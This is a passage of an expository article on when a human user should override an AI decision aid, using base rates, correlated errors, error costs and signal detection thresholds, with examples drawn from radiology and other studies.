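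Seeing the balanced aid's recommendation lowered the odds of answering dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, while seeing the unbalanced aid's recommendation raised them by more than half. Over the 60 trials with the unbalanced aid, people also became more likely to answer dengue even before seeing its recommendation. They never found out which patients had dengue, so they may have been taking the recommendations as evidence of how common it was.

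The experiment used 46 laypeople and invented patients, so it provides little evidence about doctors. The analyses of base-rate neglect were exploratory, and the researchers acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has just seen, could explain part of the pattern.

### Counts and experience

The mammogram problem is easier when it is stated in natural frequencies, or counts of people. In this form, 8 women with cancer and 99 without it test positive. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Du and colleagues cite several studies, beginning with one by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995, in which people reasoned more accurately with natural frequencies than with probabilities. Some calculation remains, and von Felten and colleagues suggest icon arrays, pictures with one symbol per person, which have also reduced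 base-rate neglect in medical decisions.

Whether counts would improve overriding is less clear. Du and colleagues used percentages and left a comparison with counts to future work. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose a screen that does the arithmetic for the user. The user estimates how likely the hypothesis is, then the screen shows the aid's recommendation with its hit and false-alarm rates and calculates the combined probability. They have a prototype but no results from users. The formula is correct, but its result will be wrong if the user ignores the base rate in the first estimate.

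Most demonstrations of neglect state the base rate in words or figures, whereas people who use an aid every day encounter it through individual cases. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that Koehler disputed that neglect is universal as early as 1996, and that Stengård and colleagues have since tested it well beyond the low base rates typical of demonstrations. The cry-wolf effect is another reason to doubt that neglect is universal, because operators who ignored the base rate entirely would go on expecting most alarms to be true and would have no reason to stop responding.

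But people also make errors when they learn from experience. Suppose one warning sign appears 24 times and a tumour is present in 18 of those cases, while another appears 8 times and a tumour is present in 6. Both are right 75% of the time, yet people tend to judge the more frequent sign the better predictor, apparently because they remember the 18 tumours and do not divide by 24. Psychologists have documented this "cue-density effect" since about 1980. Shavit argues that it is a second kind of base-rate neglect, in which people overlook how common the evidence is rather than how common the condition is. Shavit also proposes an experiment to separate the two kinds, which nobody has yet run. If the effect carries over to AI aids, people will judge an aid that raises many alarms to be more informative than an equally trustworthy one that raises few.

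Rare signals also give people little experience to learn from. At a base rate of 1%, a user who has judged 100 cases has a 37% chance of never having encountered a signal.

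## When the user and the aid make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the user is as accurate on the cases the aid gets wrong as on the cases it gets right. That is seldom realistic. Faint tumours, for example, are hard for both the user and the aid to detect, so the user will tend to miss the ones the aid misses.

Suppose half of the scans are clear and half are murky. The aid is right on 99% of the clear ones and 81% of the murky ones, and the user is right on 95% and 65%. Their averages are still 90% and 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on about 34 scans in 1,000, compared with 20 if all scans were equally hard.

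The coefficient φ (phi) measures how far the errors of two judges go together. It is the ordinary correlation between their scores when each judge gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Independent errors have a φ of 0, and the clear and murky scans give a φ of about 0.11. A positive φ makes both kinds of disagreement rarer than the formula for independent errors implies, and by the same amount:

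user right, aid wrong = h(1 − a) − φ√[h(1 − h)a(1 − a)]

aid right, user wrong = a(1 − h) − φ√[h(1 − h)a(1 − a)]

In the running example, the square root is 0.12. If φ is 0.3, each kind of disagreement occurs in 36 fewer cases per 1,000. The user alone is right in 44 cases instead of 80, and the aid alone in 144 instead of 180.

| φ | Disagreements | Aid wrong when they disagree | Shared answer wrong when they agree | Likelihood ratio that justifies an override |
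|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 31% | 2.7% | above 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 23% | 6.9% | above 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 14% | 9.3% | above 6 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 11.1% | none is enough |

The gap between the two kinds of disagreement stays at 100 cases whatever the correlation, because it equals the difference in accuracy. The more accurate party is therefore still more likely to be right in an average disagreement. But when errors are correlated, the user needs stronger evidence to override the aid. A blurred image, with its likelihood ratio of 3, was enough when errors were independent. With φ at 0.3, it raises the odds that the aid is wrong from 44:144 to 132:144, a probability of 48%, so the user should still follow the aid.

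The highest φ these two accuracies allow is 0.67. At that value, the aid is right in every case the user gets right, so overriding it never improves accuracy. Even a user who always knew which of the two to believe would get only 900 cases right, compared with 944 at a φ of 0.3 and 980 if errors were independent.

### Why agreement reassures less

When the user and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, disagreements reveal fewer of the aid's errors. At a φ of 0.3, the user makes the same mistake in 56 of the aid's 100 errors, up from 20 when errors are independent. Checking disagreements also becomes less efficient, because the aid is only about three times as likely to be wrong in a disputed case as in an agreed one, down from about eleven times.

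At a φ of about 0.56, the aid is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the user agrees with it, so the user's opinion doesn't help predict whether the aid is right. A user who copied the aid's answers and changed one in eight at random would produce the same figures. Above 0.56, agreement is slight evidence against the aid.

Shared errors reduce the value of agreement more when a condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI system each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If only one of them has assessed a patient, and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag the disease and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if half of the AI's false alarms are also false alarms by the physician,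 perhaps because the same harmless shadow misleads both, the chance after two flags is at most 12%.

### Shared evidence and private information

When a user and an aid examine the same X-ray, the image is shared evidence. If the user detects only part of what the aid detects in it, and has no other information, the user's verdict adds nothing to the aid's. Private information is what only one of them has. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's history suggests pus from pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. An algorithm given only the image cannot use this history.

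Suppose half of all patients have a tumour and the aid in the running example reports one, which makes the odds of a tumour 9 to 1. The patient's history contains a fact twelve times as common among patients without a tumour as among those with one. The odds fall to 9 to 12, a 43% chance of a tumour, so the user should override the aid if both kinds of error are equally bad. The user's own accuracy doesn't enter into this calculation, so someone who reads scans much worse than the aid can still be right to override it because of the patient's history.

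The main reason for a weaker judge to override an aid is knowing something the aid doesn't account for. Other good reasons are usually versions of this one. A photographer who distrusts automatic exposure in snow has such knowledge, and so does a physician who knows that a disease is much rarer locally than in the aid's training data. By contrast, a strong impression from the same image is a poor reason to override an aid that reads images better than the user does.

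The clue must also be new to the aid. If the patient's history mentions an old operation and the aid has already accounted for the scar it left on the X-ray, a user who adjusts for the scar again counts it twice. Aids also have information that users lack, such as patterns from thousands of earlier patients, and it deserves weight because it is new to the user.

### Correlation neglect

A user who treats two opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence shows correlation neglect. In the running example with φ at 0.3, such a user would believe that the aid is wrong in 31% of disagreements, when the true figure is 23%. If the user has no other evidence, this error is harmless because both figures are below 50%, so the user follows the aid either way. But if the user has other evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2.25 and 3.3, as with blur, the error leads the user to override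 the aid when following it would be better.

Amin and colleagues analyse the problem more generally. They split the effect of giving someone an aid into two parts:

gain from the aid = value of the aid's information − behavioural penalty

The value of the aid's information is how much an ideal user would improve by adding it to their own. This depends on what the user already knows, so a very accurate aid can add little for an expert who has studied the same image. The behavioural penalty is how much the actual user loses by combining the two sources badly. If this penalty exceeds the value of the information, the user does worse with the aid than without it.

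To calculate both parts, Amin and colleagues suppose that there are many equally informative clues to some unknown quantity, such as the size of a tumour. The user averages one set of clues and the aid averages another. The overlap coefficient, λ (lambda), is the share of the aid's clues that the user already has. If the aid uses 300 clues and the user has 200 of them, λ is two thirds. The user knows how accurate each average is but thinks they are independent, and so gives the 200 shared clues too much weight. The user's expected squared error is then

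1/T + 2λτ/T²

where τ is the precision of the aid's estimate (one divided by its variance) and T is the total precision of the aid's estimate, the user's estimate and what the user knew beforehand. The first term would be the whole error if the estimates really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap.

In the next table, the user has 300 clues, λ is two thirds, and the user's prior knowledge is worth as much as the clues. The ideal user sees the same two estimates but weighs them perfectly. The figures are expected squared errors, so lower is better.

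| Aid's clues | User alone | Aid alone | User with aid | Ideal user with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 450 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The weak aid contains useful information, as the last column shows, but makes this user perform slightly worse. The medium aid helps, and the pair does better than either alone. The strong aid also helps the user, but it would do better alone.

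That sequence is one of three patterns that Amin and colleagues find as AI improves. It occurs when λ is between one half and an upper limit, which is 0.75 with these numbers. When λ is two thirds, the user with the aid does best only while the aid has between 200 and about 330 clues.

If λ is below one half, most of the aid's clues are new to the user, and even a weak aid helps. The pair does best until the aid becomes much stronger than the user, after which the aid does best alone. If λ is above the upper limit, the pair never beats the better of the two, so whichever is better should decide alone.

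The split into value and penalty holds for any way of combining the opinions, at least for squared error and a family of related measures, but the cutoff at one half and the three patterns depend on assuming bell curves, squared error and a user who ignores the overlap completely. Amin and colleagues also treat λ as fixed while AI improves, reasoning that a better system draws more clues at random from the same pool. A new kind of data, such as the patient's history, would change λ.

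They conclude that automation will eventually be the best option unless people learn to use AI better, but their model leaves an exception. The aid alone can be best only once it has at least as many clues as the user, which never happens if the user can examine the patient and will therefore always have more clues than the aid. The aid alone is also never best when the user is ideal, because in this model another opinion cannot make an ideal user's decisions worse.

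### Experiments with shared evidence

Correlation reduces what even a perfect pair can gain. If the user and aid in the running example could pool the strength of their evidence perfectly, they would be right 94% of the time with independent noise and 91% with a correlation of 0.3 between their noise. At a correlation of 0.66 they would be right 90% of the time, the same as the aid alone. (This is a correlation between strengths of evidence, not between right and wrong answers, so it differs from φ.)

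*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which a person and an automatic alarm together were worse at separating signals from noise the more their information overlapped. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, as is probably usual outside the laboratory.

It is less clear that people use the aid worse when its evidence overlaps with their own. In a laboratory task, people judged numbers as signal or noise, with and without an automated aid. The aid's observations were correlated with the participants' own in one group but not in the other. Overall, the two groups used the aid equally efficiently. This may be because people often give aids too little weight. Correlated evidence deserves less weight, so that habit might partly make up for ignoring the correlation.

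### Radiologists with an AI model

The best evidence on correlation neglect among professionals comes from the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which they first reported in 2023. The estimates below are from the latest version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), except those on who should decide each case, which are from the November 2025 revision.

The experiment involved 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For each patient they assessed, the radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, might also see the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the predictions of an AI model called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert's predictions used only the X-ray, and the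 radiologists knew this.

Most of them read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare the same person's judgement of the same case with and without AI.

Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge every case from the X-ray and history. An abnormality counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with experts, who could be wrong. The main results were similar under several other definitions.

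CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history moved their probabilities 4.0% closer to the expert standard on average, so private information helped a little. A perfect combination of a radiologist's judgement and CheXpert's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the experts'. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. They did harm when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that there was no abnormality.

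To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the reports of those who had read the same cases with and without AI:

log odds reported = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting version had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. That version also used a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's, as if the AI had looked at a different X-ray.

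An invented case shows how the two mistakes combine. An abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist who has seen the X-ray puts its probability at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. If the AI's evidence were separate from the radiologist's, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 79%, because 30% is well above the base rate. With b at 0.26, the radiologist raises it to only 59%. But if the AI's 30% is a lower estimate based on the same shadow the radiologist saw, the radiologist should probably have gone below 50%.

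Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm on its own, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction never makes a decision worse. But radiologists sometimes adjusted in the wrong direction, which can make decisions worse. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with AI than without it, while the ideal reasoner in the analysis would have reported lower ones. Of the three versions the researchers compared, only the one with correlation neglect reproduced this pattern.

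Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there, which counts against the alternative explanation that they only ever raise them, for fear of being sued over a missed disease. The case for correlation neglect still has weaknesses. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the preferred version of their equation predicts effects much smaller than the real ones. Where it implies that AI should help, the average distance from the expert standard fell by 0.095, compared with a predicted fall of only 0.018.

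Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for the radiologist's time. They focused on airspace opacity, the cloudy patches in the earlier example. If missing one costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist grows to about half, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every case to unaided radiologists, the policy with the fewest costly errors also saved about $5 of radiologist time per patient.

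This result depends on how these radiologists combined the evidence. If they had combined it perfectly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist using AI. They had studied 50 examples of the AI's output before starting, but the experiment did not test whether longer training or practice would correct their mistakes.

Another remedy is to change the aid. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI to focus on information people don't already use, and Amin and colleagues make a similar proposal. Such an aid could be less accurate alone and still help the user more. If it were right 85% of the time and its errors were independent of the user's, both would be wrong in 30 cases in 1,000, compared with 56 for the 90% aid with φ at 0.3. But the user would have to be good at telling which of the two to believe. A user who always followed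 the aid would get 50 more cases in 1,000 right with the 90% aid.

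## How the costs of errors move the override threshold

If wrongly overriding an aid and wrongly following it are equally bad, a user should override the aid whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. In practice, one mistake is usually worse. A radiologist who wrongly overrides a tumour alarm delays a cancer patient's treatment, while one who wrongly follows the alarm sends a healthy patient for needless tests.

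Let P be the probability that the aid is wrong, Lo the cost of overriding an aid that is right, and Lf the cost of following one that is wrong. Overriding does harm only if the aid is right, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × Lo. The expected cost of following is P × Lf. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

P > Lo / (Lo + Lf)

The right-hand side is the override threshold, which is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 20% when following a wrong aid is four times as bad as overriding a right one. Equivalently, the user should override when the odds that the aid is wrong exceed Lo/Lf. In the running example, those odds are 4 to 9 in an average disagreement, so the user should override only if following a wrong aid is more than 2.25 times as bad as overriding a right one.

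Whether a mistake counts as Lo or Lf depends on the aid's report, so a user needs two thresholds. In this table, the loss from a miss is four times the loss from a false alarm.

| Aid reports | Overriding a correct aid causes | Following a wrong aid causes | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal | a miss | a false alarm | 80% |
| No signal | a false alarm | a miss | 20% |

If half of all cases contain a signal and a miss costs as much as four false alarms, the user should follow every alarm but override the aid when it gives no alarm and they see a signal. When the two disagree, the aid is wrong 31% of the time, whichever of them reports a signal. Over 1,000 cases, this policy leads to 10 misses and 140 false alarms, which together cost as much as 180 false alarms. Always following the aid leads to 50 misses and 50 false alarms, which cost as much as 250. The policy therefore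 reduces the total cost of errors, even though it lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%.

### The same threshold in medicine and engineering

Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the threshold in the 1970s. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) write it as 1/(r + 1), where r is the loss from failing to treat a sick patient divided by the loss from treating a healthy one. Replacing "the patient is sick" with "the aid is wrong" and "treat" with "override" makes r equal to Lf/Lo and the two formulas identical.

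Each cost in the formula is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in the same situation. For example, a drug's bad side effects lower the cost of failing to treat a sick patient, because the untreated patient avoids them.

It is often hard to put a number on how bad an error would be, so Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability and working out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify acting. They describe a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be. A user who thinks there is a 20% chance that the aid is wrong can likewise ask whether following a wrong recommendation would be more than four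 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

Overriding a correct answer does little harm (Lo is small) only if the user has a safe alternative, such as asking a supervisor who knows the answer. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India who consult a chatbot. It argues that a worker who rejects a correct answer merely falls back on the existing standard of care, whereas one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. That would make Lo small and justify overriding on slight suspicion. But a worker who replaces the chatbot's correct dose with a different one also gives the wrong dose.

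Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected costs to decide whether a person or an automatic system should handle a whole class of cases. Their criterion combines each party's miss and false-alarm rates with the base rate and the costs of errors. Suppose an aid has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, compared with 80% and 20% for the user. If half of the cases contain a signal, the aid should decide if a miss costs more than 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to cost more than 165 times as much. Only cases where the user and the aid disagree affect this comparison, because when they agree the outcome is the same whoever decides. Under the override rule, the user makes the same choice separately for each disagreement.

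### An alarm the user cannot confirm

In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a signal is present in 2.2% of the cases where the aid raises an alarm and the user sees nothing. The aid is wrong in the other 97.8%, but the user should still follow it if a miss is costly enough relative to a false alarm. If a miss costs 20 times as much, the user should override when the probability that the aid is wrong exceeds 20/21, or 95.2%, so the user should override here. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the threshold rises to 98.0%, and the user should follow the aid.

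If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the user should follow an alarm when the chance of a signal is above 4.8%. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the threshold falls to 2.0%.

Of the 810 unconfirmed alarms in 10,000 cases, 18 are real. Following them all causes 792 false alarms, and overriding them all causes 18 misses. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the 18 misses cost as much as 360 false alarms, so overriding is better. At 50 times, they cost as much as 900, so following is better. The two policies cost the same at 44 times. Near that ratio, a user who slightly misjudges the costs loses little.

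### When to check first

The user can often also investigate before deciding. A check that always reveals the truth is worth making if it costs less than the expected loss from the better of the two immediate choices. The next table gives these losses for a single unconfirmed alarm, in units of the cost of a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | Expected loss from overriding | Expected loss from following | Most a perfect check is worth |
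|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 4.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the user should check the alarm when checking costs less than 0.44 units. Above a ratio of 44 to 1, the user would follow the alarm without checking, so a check only prevents them from acting on false alarms, and a higher cost of misses doesn't make it more valuable.

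Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, set two thresholds for this choice. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. If a perfect check costs 0.2 units and a miss costs 20, the lower threshold is 0.2/20, or 1%, and the upper one is 1 − 0.2, or 80%. An alarm with a 2.2% chance of being real is therefore worth checking.

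Real checks are imperfect, which lowers their value. If a check has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and its errors are independent of the earlier ones, its value at 20 to 1 falls from 0.44 to 0.30. A check with rates of 60% and 40% has no value, because even a positive result raises the chance of a signal only to 3.3%. This is still below the 4.8% threshold, so the user would override whatever the result.

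This assumes that the check has a fixed cutoff. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests produce a number, so the doctor can choose how high it must be to count as positive. According to the paper, ignoring this leads to too little testing. With a stricter cutoff, the weak check might have a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. A positive result would then raise the chance of a signal to 5.8%, enough to change the decision, although the check would still be worth less than 0.01 units.

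### Costs already built into the aid

An aid that gives yes-or-no verdicts has a cutoff, and any cutoff implies a view of the costs. Anyone who knows an aid's beta can find that view by working backwards from the rule for the best beta:

implied cost of a miss, in false alarms = odds against a signal ÷ beta

The aid in the running example has a beta of 1. That setting is right if half of all cases contain a signal and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, it is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For a user who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad, the aid raises too many alarms, and overriding the unconfirmed ones corrects for that.

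A user who agrees with the designer about the costs can make the opposite mistake of counting them twice. Suppose the base rate is 1% and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The table compares two cutoffs for an aid with the same d' of 2.56.

| | Cutoff for equal costs | Cutoff for misses 50 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 6% |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 75% | 12% |
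| Chance of a signal if only the user reports one | 2.7% | 0.7% |

At these costs, a user should report a signal if its chance is above 2.0%. With the first cutoff, a user who sees a signal should override the aid's silence. With the second, the user should follow the aid's silence, which is much more trustworthy because the designer has lowered the cutoff to account for the high cost of misses. A user who overrides that silence because misses are costly, without allowing for the lower cutoff, would catch 12 more signals in 10,000 cases but raise about 1,860 more false alarms. Those false alarms would cost about three times as much as missing the 12 signals.

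The user still needs to take the costs into account. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a formula for an aided user's best criterion. The costs appear in it once, and the aid's cutoff matters only through the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. A user who knows the actual rates can therefore apply the costs in the ordinary way without knowing what the designer intended.

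In practice, the same error cost can be counted twice, because designers and users often respond to the same danger. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, notes that baggage screeners who expect punishment for missing a weapon may lower their own criterion, even though the designer should already have lowered the aid's criterion for the same reason.

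An aid can be designed to account for how its user will react. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an AI adviser for a diagnosis in which a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the expert readier to accept advice that a disease is present. The adviser was designed to account for this, and nearly all its advice was to change a negative diagnosis to a positive one. It added more value than an adviser designed for the diagnostic task alone.

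An aid that is told the costs of errors may still apply them incorrectly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested language models on yes-or-no decisions with the costs of both kinds of error stated, and models without special training failed even at these.

### Aids tuned for few misses or few false alarms

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how an aid's cutoff affects its users. Their 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood in a mouse's brain vessel is flowing or stalled. Each judged 40 videos alone, practised with one of three simulated aids, and then judged 40 more with it. Half the videos showed a stall. All three aids were right 75% of the time, but they made different errors.

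| Aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Mid-level users alone | Mid-level users with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 25% | 66% | 70% |
| Few false alarms | 55% | 5% | 68% | 72% |
| Few misses | 95% | 45% | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy across all participants rose from 66% to 73%, with no significant difference between the aids. But the 33 mid-level users gained most from the aid tuned to have few misses. Inkpen and colleagues attribute this to the participants' own errors. Working alone, they recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so an aid that caught nearly every stall made up for their main weakness.

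Only eight mid-level users had the aid with few misses, so the size of their gain is uncertain. If their errors were independent of the aid's, even the best rule for combining the two verdicts would have brought them to about 77% at most. Some participants went beyond comparing verdicts and rewatched the video when the aid reported a stall they had not seen, an easy check that only an alarm prompts. They did not need to know how the aid was tuned, and most did not know. When asked which kind of error it made more often, 62% thought it made both equally often.

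*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an earlier study of cockpit alerts, also supports a low cutoff. Alerts that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. Neither result shows that tuning an aid to avoid misses is always better. Users who already catch most signals but raise many false alarms should gain more from an aid tuned to avoid false alarms.

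### Users who set the cutoff themselves

If the right cutoff depends on the user's costs, one option is to let users choose it. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, had 72 engineering students run a simulated production line. Their only evidence about whether each product was faulty was a red or green light. They set the light's cutoff and could change it after every ten products. In some batches students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these costs were reversed. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty. The students knew the costs and the base rate.

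Reversing the costs should have changed beta by a factor of 5.8. The students changed it by a factor of about 1.6, and practice did not bring them closer. Those who could also see the predictive values that each cutoff would produce adjusted almost perfectly to the base rate but hardly at all to the costs.

In a second experiment, Botzer and colleagues started from the same situation and changed either the base rate or the costs, each by enough to move the best cutoff the same distance. (Distances here are in the logarithm of beta.) Students who saw predictive values moved their cutoff slightly too far when the base rate changed, but only about a third of the way to the new best cutoff when the costs changed.

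Many students said they had aimed for about 95% on one measure and 85% on the other, for example by making green lights correct 95% of the time and red lights 85%. Students who did this adjusted for the base rate, which affects predictive values, but not for the costs of errors. When misses are very costly, the best aid may be one whose alarms are often wrong, and the students were apparently reluctant to choose such an aid.

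Ignoring the costs did limited damage here. In the standard model, the average cutoffs of the students who saw predictive values would have raised losses only about 10% above the minimum. These students actually lost 8.7 points per product, compared with a minimum of about 5, probably because individual settings varied widely and some students did not always follow the light. Students who saw only the costs and the base rate still lost more, at 11.8 points.

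### How people respond to payoffs

When costs or base rates change, people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from industrial inspection, dental images and military target detection, both with and without aids. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) reports the same pattern with about 200 people in each condition, both when rewards favoured one answer and when expectations did.

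Probability matching may partly explain why people adjust too little. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019), people adjusted better to changing base rates when they set the criterion directly than when they chose between two answers, which is consistent with this explanation. But Botzer's students also set the criterion directly and still adjusted too little to costs.

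Another cause is that people are reluctant to disregard evidence, even when it is poor. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) describes a memory test in which participants had little or nothing to remember and one kind of error was much worse than the other. They could have avoided the worse error by nearly always giving the safe answer, but they made it at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after every trial. Results were similar with a financial penalty. A user who should follow every alarm because misses are so harmful may likewise keep overriding alarms because of a weak impression.

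Doctors respond to costs. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the harms of treatment grew relative to its benefits. But a model that combined expected costs with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than one based on expected costs alone, even though the descriptions included guidance on when treatment was justified.

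Recent experiments with AI advice have mostly raised the stakes of both errors alike. Doubling both Lo and Lf doesn't change the override threshold, so higher stakes justify more effort but not more or less overriding. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed imaginary creatures with an aid that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group stood to lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. This group took longer over its decisions than the other group but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the aid's wrong advice. The difference was modest and the groups were small.

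*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports much larger experiments in which money had a more encouraging effect. The 3,132 participants were asked about obscure visual details in films, on which the AI was almost always wrong, and could decline to answer. In some conditions they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

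In the third of these studies, the money led participants with access to the AI to consult it less, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%, while participants without the AI declined 41%. Both groups gave so few correct answers that they would have earned more by declining every question.

The participants with AI may have used roughly the right threshold but misjudged their chance of being right. In an earlier study in the series, people who had the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without the AI. Someone who really had a 74% chance of being right should have answered.

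## Using the strength of one's own evidence: the contingent criterion model

A user who knows only the two verdicts should never override a more accurate aid if both kinds of error are equally bad and signals are neither rare nor very common. But users also know how strong their own evidence is. Suppose an aid reports a tumour and two radiologists disagree with it. One thinks the scan looks slightly more healthy than not, while the other sees completely normal tissue. The second has the better reason to override.

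The contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, shows how to use such differences when the aid gives only a yes-or-no verdict. It has three steps:

1. The aid reports a signal or no signal.
2. The user moves their criterion to make agreement easier. If the aid reports a signal, they lower it, so that weaker evidence is enough for them to say "signal". If the aid reports no signal, they raise it.
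3. The user compares their own evidence with the new criterion and decides.

The user therefore overrides only when their own evidence is strong enough to fall on the far side of the moved criterion. The best distance to move it follows from the usual rule for beta, with the aid's verdict already taken into account:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

criterion = ln(β) / d'

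Here p is the probability of a signal given the aid's verdict, d' is the user's own sensitivity, and ln is the natural logarithm. The criterion is a distance in standard deviations from the midpoint between the user's noise and signal curves. At a distance x from that midpoint, the likelihood ratio is e^(d'x). Setting this ratio equal to β and solving for x gives the second formula.

### A worked example

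Suppose an unbiased aid has a d' of 3 and its user has a d' of 2. Half of the cases contain a signal, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Working alone, the aid is right 93.3% of the time and the user is right 84.1% of the time.

When the aid reports a signal, p is 0.933, so β is 0.067/0.933, or 0.072. Its logarithm is −2.64, and dividing by 2 gives a criterion of −1.32. When the aid reports no signal, the criterion is +1.32. Without the aid it would be 0.

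The next table shows what this means for a user whose aid has just reported a signal. The odds of a signal are then 14 to 1, and the user multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of their own evidence.

| User's evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a signal | User's verdict alone | Best verdict with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.4 | 99% | signal | signal |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 84% | no signal | signal |
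| −1 | 0.14 | 65% | no signal | signal |
| −1.32 | 0.07 | 50% | no signal | either |
| −2 | 0.02 | 20% | no signal | no signal |

The noise curve peaks at −1, so evidence of that strength is typical of a case without a signal, but the user should still follow the aid. An override is justified only when the case looks more clearly free of a signal than most signal-free cases do.

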